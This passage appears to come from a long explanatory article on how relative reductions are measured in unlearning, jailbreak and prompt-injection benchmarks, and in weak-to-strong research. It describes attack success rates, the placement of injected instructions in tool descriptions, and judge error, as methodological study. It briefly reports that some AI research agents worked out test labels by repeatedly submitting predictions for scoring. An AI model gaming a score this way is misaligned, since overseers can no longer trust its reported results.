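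Small values of PrivLeak are hard to tell apart. The method proposed in *GROM* scores −3.80% on the news articles and −0.22% on the books. If *R* is about 0.5, these correspond to differences in AUC of 0.019 and 0.001. With 500 independent texts in each group, a single AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.018, although some of this error cancels out of the difference when both models are tested on the same texts. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the attack used to compute PrivLeak can give very different results on different random samples of the data.

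### The spread among retrained models

Retraining twice on the same data gives two different models, which is another source of error that testing more texts can't remove. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. The paper's system, MoME, keeps what it learns from deleted people's data in separate parameters that an operator can switch off.

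A model retrained without the deleted people still ranked another picture of the right person first in 90.3% of searches, because it is designed to match people who were not in its training data. Zero on this measure would therefore make no sense as a target, so Chen and colleagues compare MoME with retrained models, using a score called Forgetting-Rank. For each deleted picture, they rank the tested model's loss among the losses of models that never trained on that picture. They scale the ranks to lie between 0 and 1 and average them. A model interchangeable with those models should score 0.5 on average, while one that retains information about the pictures will have lower losses and a lower score.

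On Market-1501, a dataset of pedestrians, the retrained models' own scores had a standard deviation of 0.085, which is 5.8 times the roughly 0.015 that theory predicts. One reason is that a model's losses on different pictures are correlated. A training run that happens to end with slightly lower losses will rank low on many pictures at once, so the 376 deleted people do not provide 376 independent tests.

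Measured against the wider, actual spread, a score of 0.46 is less than half a standard deviation below 0.5, so it is weak evidence of leftover memory. Using the predicted spread would put it 2.7 standard deviations below 0.5 and make it look like leftover memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that the test can detect only shifts of about 0.17 or more. With the separate parameters switched on, MoME's score fell by 0.40, to the lowest possible value. With them switched off, it scored between 0.487 and 0.538 on three datasets, within the range of the retrained models each time.

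The factor of 5.8 is a rough estimate from a few retrained models, for one statistic on one dataset. It still suggests that an error bar based only on the number of test items can be much too narrow when the denominator or the target comes from a single retrained model.

An average can also hide a small failure. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues deliberately let the model train on data about 2% of the people it was supposed to forget. The average score did not reveal this, but when they ranked everyone individually, all 14 of those people were among the 15 most suspicious out of 676.

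Even when retrained models are the reference, the percentage removed depends on the metric. On Market-1501, an unlearning method called SSD lowered the AUC of one membership attack from 0.99 to 0.28. Retrained models scored 0.50, so the removal was 145%. On a 100-point scale for finding pictures of the deleted people, SSD lowered the score from 99.9 to 99.4. Retrained models scored 77.3, so the removal on this metric was only 2%.

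### The most revealing of several answers

Most unlearning tests record one answer per question, usually the model's most likely one. Real users can ask again and get a different answer. The measure leak@k, introduced by Reisizadeh and colleagues, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. To estimate it, they generate *n* = 200 answers to each question. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and *c* of them leak, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one leak is:

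1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 2 of the 200 answers leak, the result is 1% for *k* = 1 and 87% for *k* = 128.

The baseline and the ceiling also rise with *k*. The table gives leak@k on TOFU for three unlearning methods, scored with an automatic check of whether the response implies the correct answer. In the last two columns, the ceiling is the retrained model's leak@k at the same *k*.

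| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 128 | Share removed, *k* = 1 | Share removed, *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 69% | 53% |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 150% | 127% |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | 201% | 108% |

With 128 attempts per question, even the model that never saw the forget set produces an accepted answer to 62% of the questions. The ranking of methods also changes with the number of attempts. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO when each model answers each question once, but slightly more with 128 attempts.

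The ratio is meaningless unless both scores use the same *k*. NPO's relative reduction is 28% with one answer from each model and 16% with 128 from each. Dividing NPO's single-answer score by the original model's 128-answer score would give a reduction of 77%. Dividing NPO's 128-answer score by the original model's single-answer score would make the unlearned model appear to leak 2.6 times as much as the original.

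On multiple-choice tests, the score expected from chance also rises with the number of tries. Someone who guesses at random among four options on each try will be right at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − 0.75^*k*, which is 25% for one try and 90% for eight. The NPO model that scored 26% on WMDP-bio got the same score at every *k* that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested. Random guessing would have scored higher as *k* increased, so the model was probably repeating its first answer to each question.

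### Recovery by further training

A low score may mean that the knowledge has gone or only that the model no longer expresses it. One way to find out is to train the unlearned model further and see how much comes back. The fraction recovered is:

accuracy of the unlearned model after further training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

Suppose the model in the four-choice example rises from 30% to 58% after training on other biology questions. The same training raises the original model from 65% to 68%, perhaps by teaching it the format. The fraction recovered is 58/68, or 85%. Dividing by the original's earlier 65% would give 89%, which counts the benefit of practice as recovered knowledge.

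A model that never saw the data also needs the same training. If its score rises from 35% to 50%, the extra questions are teaching new biology, and much of the apparent recovery is ordinary learning. Subtracting its 50% from the numerator and denominator gives a recovery of (58 − 50) / (68 − 50), or 44%. Without subtraction, a model that recovered nothing and guessed would still appear to have recovered 25/68, or 37%.

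The measure comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), which applied unlearning to all the facts in a dataset, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts were chosen to be independent, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so that learning some wouldn't help the model guess the others. If this works, any improvement on the test facts must come from information that was still in the model. For facts learned during pretraining (the main stage of training on general text), retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for all three unlearning methods tested. This result is for versions of the methods that kept at least 95% of the model's accuracy on other material. If the original accuracy were 65% on four-choice questions, a ratio of 88% would mean recovering 80% of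 the accuracy above chance.

A correction later changed the result for one of the four datasets, a set of random names and birthdays that the models had learned by fine-tuning. A reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains that after fixing this, the researchers could no longer recover any of the unlearned birthdays. The results for facts learned in pretraining did not change. Unlearning may therefore look more permanent on benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach their facts by fine-tuning, than it would be for knowledge learned in pretraining.

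In later work, Yan and colleagues trained an NPO model on a random part of the forget set and found that more than 100 steps could undo the unlearning. This attack is realistic, but it can also reteach the facts. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* applies standard unlearning methods to a two-layer network whose stored knowledge researchers can read directly from its weights. They can then check whether a method removed a concept or only suppressed it, without inferring this from retraining.

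Another option is to measure how much training a full recovery takes. Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model should need if the information has actually been removed. Shilov and colleagues supplied a baseline in their Wikipedia experiment by also retraining the two models whose training data had been filtered. They fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model.

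| Method | Biology tokens needed | Relative to RMU | Relative to the strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 6.5 | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 7.1 | 1.00 |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | 7.1 | 1.00 |

Gradient masking is seven times as resistant to relearning as RMU, but no more resistant than strict filtering. The comparison with strict filtering is more informative about whether the knowledge is gone, because the strictly filtered model is the closest of these to one that never saw any biology. Relearning after RMU took 13 million tokens, about a tenth of the biology in the original dataset, so that model probably still had most of what it had learned. These token counts measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge, whereas the token-equivalent leakage in the TinyStories experiment measures how much got in.

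A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, and the gradient-masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general text. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when their general performance matched the gradient-masked model's, and then fine-tuned them on biology. Late in fine-tuning, the gradient-masked model's loss converged with the weakly filtered model's. The gradient-masked model's small lead over the weak filter in the table, 92 million tokens against 85 million, may therefore reflect its weaker general performance.

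## Red-team benchmarks: attack success relative to an undefended model

In a red-team test, people or programs attack an AI system to see whether it will do something its developer has forbidden. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A defence's relative reduction is the fraction by which it lowers the undefended model's attack success rate. That baseline rate depends on the number of attempts, the requests, the judge and the choice of undefended model, so two teams can test the same defence and report very different reductions.

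Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The estimands must match, meaning that they share the same definition of success, population of goals and attacker resources. The measurements must also be valid, so the test requests must represent those goals and the judge must apply that definition.

### Equal numbers of attempts

One of their examples is a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Each jailbreak got about 50 attempts at a request and counted as successful if any attempt worked. The baseline was a single attempt with the unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model that was among the safest in the study, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best jailbreak reached 88%.

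Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. With equal attempts, the best jailbreak's lead falls from 57 percentage points to 5. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model, so they did worse than repeating the unmodified requests. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges and the repeated requests ran at a temperature of 2.0, which makes a model's choice of words unusually random.

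Repeating a request can change the baseline at ordinary settings too. Nguyen and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one attempt per request, none succeeded according to any of their three judging methods. With 100 attempts, 50% succeeded according to an AI judge with strict instructions, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. The baseline is therefore zero with one attempt, which makes a relative reduction undefined, and about half with 100. For an attack that gets five answers per request, they recommend measuring the baseline by asking the unmodified request both once and five times.

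A useful defence can look harmful when the defended and undefended success rates come from different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported results for prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 17.8% of cases with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, they succeeded in 57.1% by the 200th, a relative reduction of 27%. Dividing 57.1% by the one-attempt baseline of 17.8% would instead suggest that the safeguards had tripled the success rate.

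Even with equal attempts, the reduction depends on their number, as it did for the unlearned models scored with leak@k. Suppose a filter halves the chance that any single attempt succeeds, and every goal is equally difficult:

| Chance per attempt | Success within 50 attempts | Reduction, 1 attempt | Reduction, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 99.5% to 92.3% | 50% | 7% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 39.5% to 22.2% | 50% | 44% |
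| 0.1% to 0.05% | 4.9% to 2.5% | 50% | 49% |

In the first row, the filter does little against a persistent attacker, although it halves the success of someone who tries once.

Real goals differ in difficulty, so researchers can't convert a one-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate without knowing how much they differ. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that each goal has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts *N*, the share of goals that the attacker has still not achieved is approximately:

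Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × *N*^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means many goals have almost no chance of success, so further attempts add few successes.

Two models can have the same one-attempt attack success rate of 20% but different rates over 50 attempts. If α is 1 and β is 4, most goals have a moderate chance of being achieved on each attempt, and an attacker achieves 93% of them within 50 attempts. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.4, attacks nearly always succeed on a few goals and almost never on most others, so the attacker achieves only 46% within 50 attempts. A defence that turned the first model into the second would roughly halve the success rate over 50 attempts but leave the one-attempt rate unchanged.

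Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the temperature of Llama 2 models. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 attempts rose steadily, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. They also found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. Unless a paper's researchers logged every attempt, nobody can correct its comparison afterwards.

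### Requests that are not harmful

A model may properly answer some supposedly harmful test requests. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Without a jailbreak, the models' average attack success rates ranged from 31% to 52%, with rates as high as 94% in categories such as adult content. One request in that category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering many of these requests would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

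Harmless requests raise the baseline and change which defences look good. Suppose a test has 100 requests, 30 of them harmless. An undefended model answers all 30 harmless requests and 10 of the 70 harmful ones.

| System | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered | Reported ASR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 30 | 10 | 40% | n/a |
| Filter A | 30 | 0 | 30% | 25% |
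| Filter B | 0 | 10 | 10% | 75% |

Filter A is perfect and Filter B is useless, yet Filter B's reported reduction is three times as large.

Duplicates also distort the denominator. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, are for bomb-making instructions. A filter for that one subject could affect almost 5% of the test. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 distinct requests that the leading models of the time all refused. This screening keeps out harmless requests, but a safety-trained model should then score close to zero on the unmodified requests. Testers therefore have to measure the undefended rate with a jailbreak, and the reduction they report applies only to that jailbreak.

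### How judge errors change a reduction

Suppose the true success rate is *a*. A judge correctly recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes (the false positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the test will report on average:

reported rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

If a defence lowers true success from 40% to 2%, the true reduction is 95%. With a judge whose TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, the reported rates are:

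- without the defence: 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 39.0%
- with the defence: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%

The reported reduction is 83%. The baseline is nearly right because the missed successes and false alarms almost cancel out, but nearly three quarters of the successes reported on the defended model are false alarms. A defence that stopped every attack would still have a reported success rate of 5%, so no defence could show a reduction above 87% with this judge.

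False positives cause all of this error. If the FPR were zero, both rates would be 10% too low and the ratio would be correct. Testers who know the FPR can therefore subtract it from both rates before dividing. In the example, (6.7 − 5) / (39 − 5) is 0.05, which recovers the true reduction of 95%. But the result is sensitive to the assumed FPR when few attacks succeed. Assuming 4% would give a reduction of 92%, and assuming 7% would give a reduction of more than 100%.

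The correction also assumes that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. However, its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. If the first were the undefended model and the second the defended one, a useless defence would appear to remove 23% of successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe response style of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A defence that changes how a model refuses could cause the same problem.

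Repeated attempts make false positives more likely, since a single mistake by the judge is enough to count a goal as achieved. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will count about 39.5% of goals as achieved when an attacker gets 50 answers per goal and all of them fail. Even a perfect defence could then reduce measured attack success by at most about 60%. Testers should therefore check a judge on the whole procedure, including the selection of the best answer, as well as on single answers.

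In 2024, Souly and colleagues compared automated judges of attack success with human ratings. Five people rated answers from four models, giving 1,361 median ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, while their own judge, an AI model with detailed scoring instructions, overestimated it by 0.01. The average error can be this small even if the judge overestimates success on some systems and underestimates it on others. The result also applies only to the judge they tested. Nguyen and colleagues used the same instructions with a different AI model, and warn that the original accuracy checks don't carry over.

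### Which model counts as undefended

Suppose attackers succeed on 10% of requests when a developer's chatbot runs with a filter and 40% when it runs without one. A version of the model that the developer has tuned to comply with every request answers 90%. The filtered chatbot's attack success rate is therefore 75% lower than the unfiltered chatbot's and 89% lower than the compliant version's. The 75% measures what the filter adds, while the 89% measures the combined effect of the filter and the model's safety training. A developer who attributes the full 89% to the filter overstates its effect.

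A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, is a less useful reference. It may continue a harmful request with, for example, more questions instead of an answer. Its attack success rate would then understate how much an undefended assistant could help an attacker.

Developers also use their previous model as the baseline, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5 update. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a general prompt injection test fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This 64% reduction is relative to a model that already had safety training, not an undefended one.

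### The Jailbreak Tax

A compliant model can also serve as a control for answer quality. A jailbreak may get a model to respond but impair it so much that the response is worthless. Souly and colleagues separated the two effects by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B without safety training. Dolphin already answers harmful requests, so any change in the quality of its answers must come from a change in its ability rather than its willingness. The jailbreaks that most often got safety-trained models to respond tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

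That experiment still relied on an AI judge to rate harmful answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by using questions with known answers. They took ordinary models and trained or instructed them to refuse mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. The original model, from before this step, provides the baseline:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

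Jailbroken accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions that the model didn't refuse. The jailbreak tax therefore measures the relative loss of ability separately from how well the jailbreak prevents refusals.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other methods, including a simple counter-instruction in the system prompt, barely reduced accuracy, so teaching the model to refuse had not destroyed its mathematical ability. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a jailbreak prevented refusals and how much it reduced accuracy (the tax).

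The ranking of attacks can change considerably, as an example with invented success rates shows. An attack that gets past 90% of refusals but has PAIR's tax yields correct answers to about 8% of the problems. An attack that gets past only 20% of refusals but has no tax yields correct answers to 19%. The second attack gives the attacker more than twice as many correct answers, even though its success rate is less than a quarter of the first's.

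The tax understates lost ability on four-choice questions because its denominator includes the 25% accuracy that guessing earns. The same Llama model answered 79.2% of such questions about biology correctly, so if it lost all its knowledge and guessed, the tax would be only 68%. On GSM8K, where guessing rarely works, it would be close to 100%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. These are taxes of 56% and 34%, but the model lost 85% and 51% of its accuracy above chance.

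Another weakness is that the jailbroken accuracy leaves out refused questions. If a jailbreak works mainly on easy questions, its accuracy will be too high to compare fairly with a baseline that covers every question. Calculating the baseline on only the questions the jailbroken model answered would correct this.

Mathematics problems are also only a stand-in for dangerous tasks. To get closer to real conditions, Nikolić and colleagues reworded school problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to solve the reworded versions. The baseline was the model's accuracy on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions, since unusual subjects could make the problems harder even without a jailbreak. PAIR got past more than 99% of the refusals, and the largest drop in accuracy for any jailbreak was 26%.

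### The same attack by a different route

A baseline applies only to the route by which the attack reaches the model. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. The models used software tools, one of which belonged to an attacker. The researchers hid the same malicious instruction either in that tool's output or in the description telling the model what the tool does.

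Moving the instruction from the output to the description reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 44.9%. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the ranking for one location is a very poor predictor of the ranking for the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed the instruction in 8.8% of tests when the instruction was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. Some reversals involve models with similar rates and could be chance, but differences as large as these could not.

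GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks made through the tool's output, but an average of 29.4% of attacks made through the tool's description succeeded. A developer who tested only the output would have a baseline of zero, so they couldn't calculate a reduction and might decide that the model needed no defence.

Sakib and colleagues also tested three defences on three models in the banking tasks. The first repeats the user's request after the tool's output, the second marks the output as untrusted data, and the third removes tools before the model sees their descriptions. The reductions below are calculated from their rates. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

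| Defence | ASR, output | Reduction | ASR, description | Reduction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | n/a | 51.1% | n/a | 64.6% |
| Repeat the request | 10.4% | 43% | 54.6% | −7% | 72.9% |
| Mark untrusted data | 17.4% | 4% | 53.9% | −5% | 68.8% |
| Remove tools | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 27.1% |

If testers place attacks only in the tool's output, repeating the request appears to stop almost half of those that would otherwise succeed. It didn't help against attacks placed in the tool's description, which was the more dangerous route for these models. The small increases in attack success may be due to chance. The study used one main style of malicious instruction, so results could differ with other wordings.

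### Reporting false refusals

Removing tools gives a 100% reduction in attack success by both routes, but the models then complete fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. A defence that blocks everything always scores 100%, so a relative reduction means little without a measure of how much legitimate use the defence prevents.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against false documents planted in the collections that AI systems search. Twelve did not report the false positive rate, here the share of clean documents blocked, at the threshold the defence uses. When Kumar and Sahaym tested several such defences, one that was meant to block 1% of clean documents blocked 10.3%, and another, which had no target, blocked 42%.

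The threshold can matter more than the quality of the detector. In one test, a detector missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its usual threshold, but 32.1% at a threshold that blocked 5% of clean documents. Researchers can fairly compare how much two defences reduce attack success only if they set both to the same false positive rate on the same legitimate material.

A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

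### A laboratory result with its counts

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published the counts behind a relative reduction, so readers can work out how uncertain it is. They tested classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new system, an exchange classifier, checks the model's answer together with the user's prompt instead of separately, as the previous system did, which makes coded language easier to recognise.

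Paid red-teamers looked for jailbreaks that would work on eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would provide. This threshold depends on the undefended model, so an attacker would need more detailed answers if a stronger undefended model supplied the reference answers.

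The red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the previous system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The paper describes this as 2.2 times fewer per attempt, although these counts give 2.1, a reduction of 53%. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities would be expected in the exchange classifier, only about two more than the red-teamers found.

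An exact interval for small counts shows how little this establishes. The interval is calculated from the ways the 15 vulnerabilities could divide between the systems, assuming the vulnerabilities are independent. The table includes two later systems from the same paper: a two-stage version that uses less compute, and the final version.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Share remaining | 95% interval |
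|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 13 | 695,000 | 1 | n/a |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.47 | 0.05 to 2.1 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.47 | 0.13 to 1.4 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 0.27 | 0.006 to 1.8 |
| Three newer systems together | 8 | 993,000 | 0.43 | 0.15 to 1.1 |

The exchange classifier may have removed 95% of the vulnerabilities or doubled them. Even for the three newer systems combined, the interval narrowly includes no effect. If a new system really halved the rate and received as many queries as the old one, red-teamers would need to find about 28 vulnerabilities in the old system and 14 in the new one for the interval to exclude no effect.

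These intervals are probably too narrow, since one skilled person can send thousands of related queries. The conditions also changed. The previous system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it. For the two later systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides. The query totals leave out users whose queries the classifier rarely refused, so changing the classifier can change the denominator. The table also leaves out jailbreaks that experts outside the reward programme found, which worked on all the questions against the two-stage system.

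Other evidence in the paper suggests an improvement. Four jailbreaks got the previous system to answer all eight questions, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours of work. Only one jailbreak achieved this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No one in the programme found such a jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours.

The paper also reports refusal rates, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline. The final system refused 0.05% of real users' queries. That is 87% lower than the 0.38% that an earlier Anthropic paper reported for its classifiers, but only 32% lower than the 0.073% refused by the version of the previous system that served as the baseline for vulnerabilities. All of these rates include queries that the classifier was right to refuse, so they only put an upper limit on the rate of false refusals.

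## Controlled research tasks: the share of a performance gap closed

Researchers who report relative reductions in red-team tests assume that the best possible result is zero successful attacks. Researchers who design their own training task can instead measure a ceiling by training a model under ideal conditions. They can then report how much of the gap between the baseline and that ceiling a new method closes.

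### Performance gap recovered

The best-known score of this kind is performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. Its test score is the weak performance.
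2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on labels that the teacher produces. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

PGR is a gap fraction with the teacher as the baseline. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct labels.

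On standard language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% with the largest students. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the student got larger.

A student with a lower PGR can still perform better. Suppose the teacher solves 40% of the puzzles. A student that solves 50% and has a ceiling of 60% has a PGR of 0.5. A larger student that solves 55% and has a ceiling of 90% has a PGR of 0.3. The larger student solves more puzzles but closes a smaller share of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own ceiling.

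The ceiling is also a trained model's score, so it can fall below the teacher's. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when this makes the denominator negative. If the teacher scores 90% and the ceiling is 88%, a student that drops to 86% has a PGR of 2, while one that improves to 92% has a PGR of −1. The same paper's ceilings on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, were only 7.4% and 12.6%. The gap was therefore at most 12.6 points, and each point the student gained or lost changed the PGR by at least 0.08. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between teachers gave no meaningful insight, and used test accuracy instead.

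When the denominator is positive, a negative PGR means the student did worse than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on photographs degraded in 19 ways, and this happened for 11 of them.

### AI agents that raised PGR to 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR to score AI agents doing alignment research. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and both had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents recovered about four times as much of the gap as the researchers did and left about one twenty-sixth as much unrecovered.

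Wen and colleagues chose these two models because the gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and both were quick to train. A large gap makes the ratio more stable, since a small one can leave the ratio's confidence interval unbounded. But the result then applies to students much more capable than their teachers. Such a student can improve by relying on what it already knows, and this raises PGR just as learning from the teacher does. The agents' second-best method relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training. It worked on mathematics but not on coding, where those predictions were much weaker.

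The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents trained models with many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

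Results on new datasets are less exposed to this problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on coding. Wen and colleagues retuned the methods' settings for these datasets but left the methods themselves unchanged.

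They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78.

Comparing a gain of 0.5 points with a PGR of 0.78 requires knowing the size of the production gap. If the gap was one point, the method closed half of it, and if the gap was 20 points, it closed 2.5%. In both cases the true gain could be zero. The earlier PGR also doesn't predict how many points the method should have gained, because multiplying 0.78 by the production gap assumes that the share carries over to a new model and dataset, which the trial was meant to test.

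The trial is also only weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. The method works only if the model's initial preferences between responses are fairly strong, and on the production data they were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of eliciting these preferences.

PGR also can't be calculated in the situation that motivated it. If people were supervising a model that knew more than they did, they would have no correct labels to train the ceiling model on.

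### Ten alignment failures and a perfect score as the ceiling

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a fixed ceiling instead. Their AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. The models they trained had about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the score was:

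closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents' training, and the ceiling is a perfect score of 1. A fixed ceiling has no sampling error and can never be lower than the baseline. However, a perfect score may be out of reach. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that always behaves correctly scores 0.95. It closes 90% of the gap if the baseline was 0.5, but only 50% if the baseline was 0.9. Chen and colleagues checked about 25 examples from each benchmark by hand. Even if they found no wrong labels among 25, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 11%.

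Chen and colleagues combined the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks per problem using a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. They also gave a score of zero when a benchmark got worse, so a method can't score well by improving one benchmark at the expense of another. When they had agents optimise a single prompt injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The ordinary mean of these results is 20%, while the geometric mean is zero.

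The disadvantage is that the score jumps sharply near zero. Closed fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give a score of 0, but 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give 0.20. Noise can easily cause such a difference. A method that does nothing would also appear to improve all three benchmarks about one time in eight, if their errors are independent. One method for reducing deception had a barely positive score, but in a separate test with simulated conversations it made the model more deceptive, raising its deception rating from 7.5 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale.

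### Which benchmarks the study admitted

Chen and colleagues paired a model with a problem only if every benchmark for that problem had a baseline between 0.05 and 0.9 and at least 25 scorable samples.

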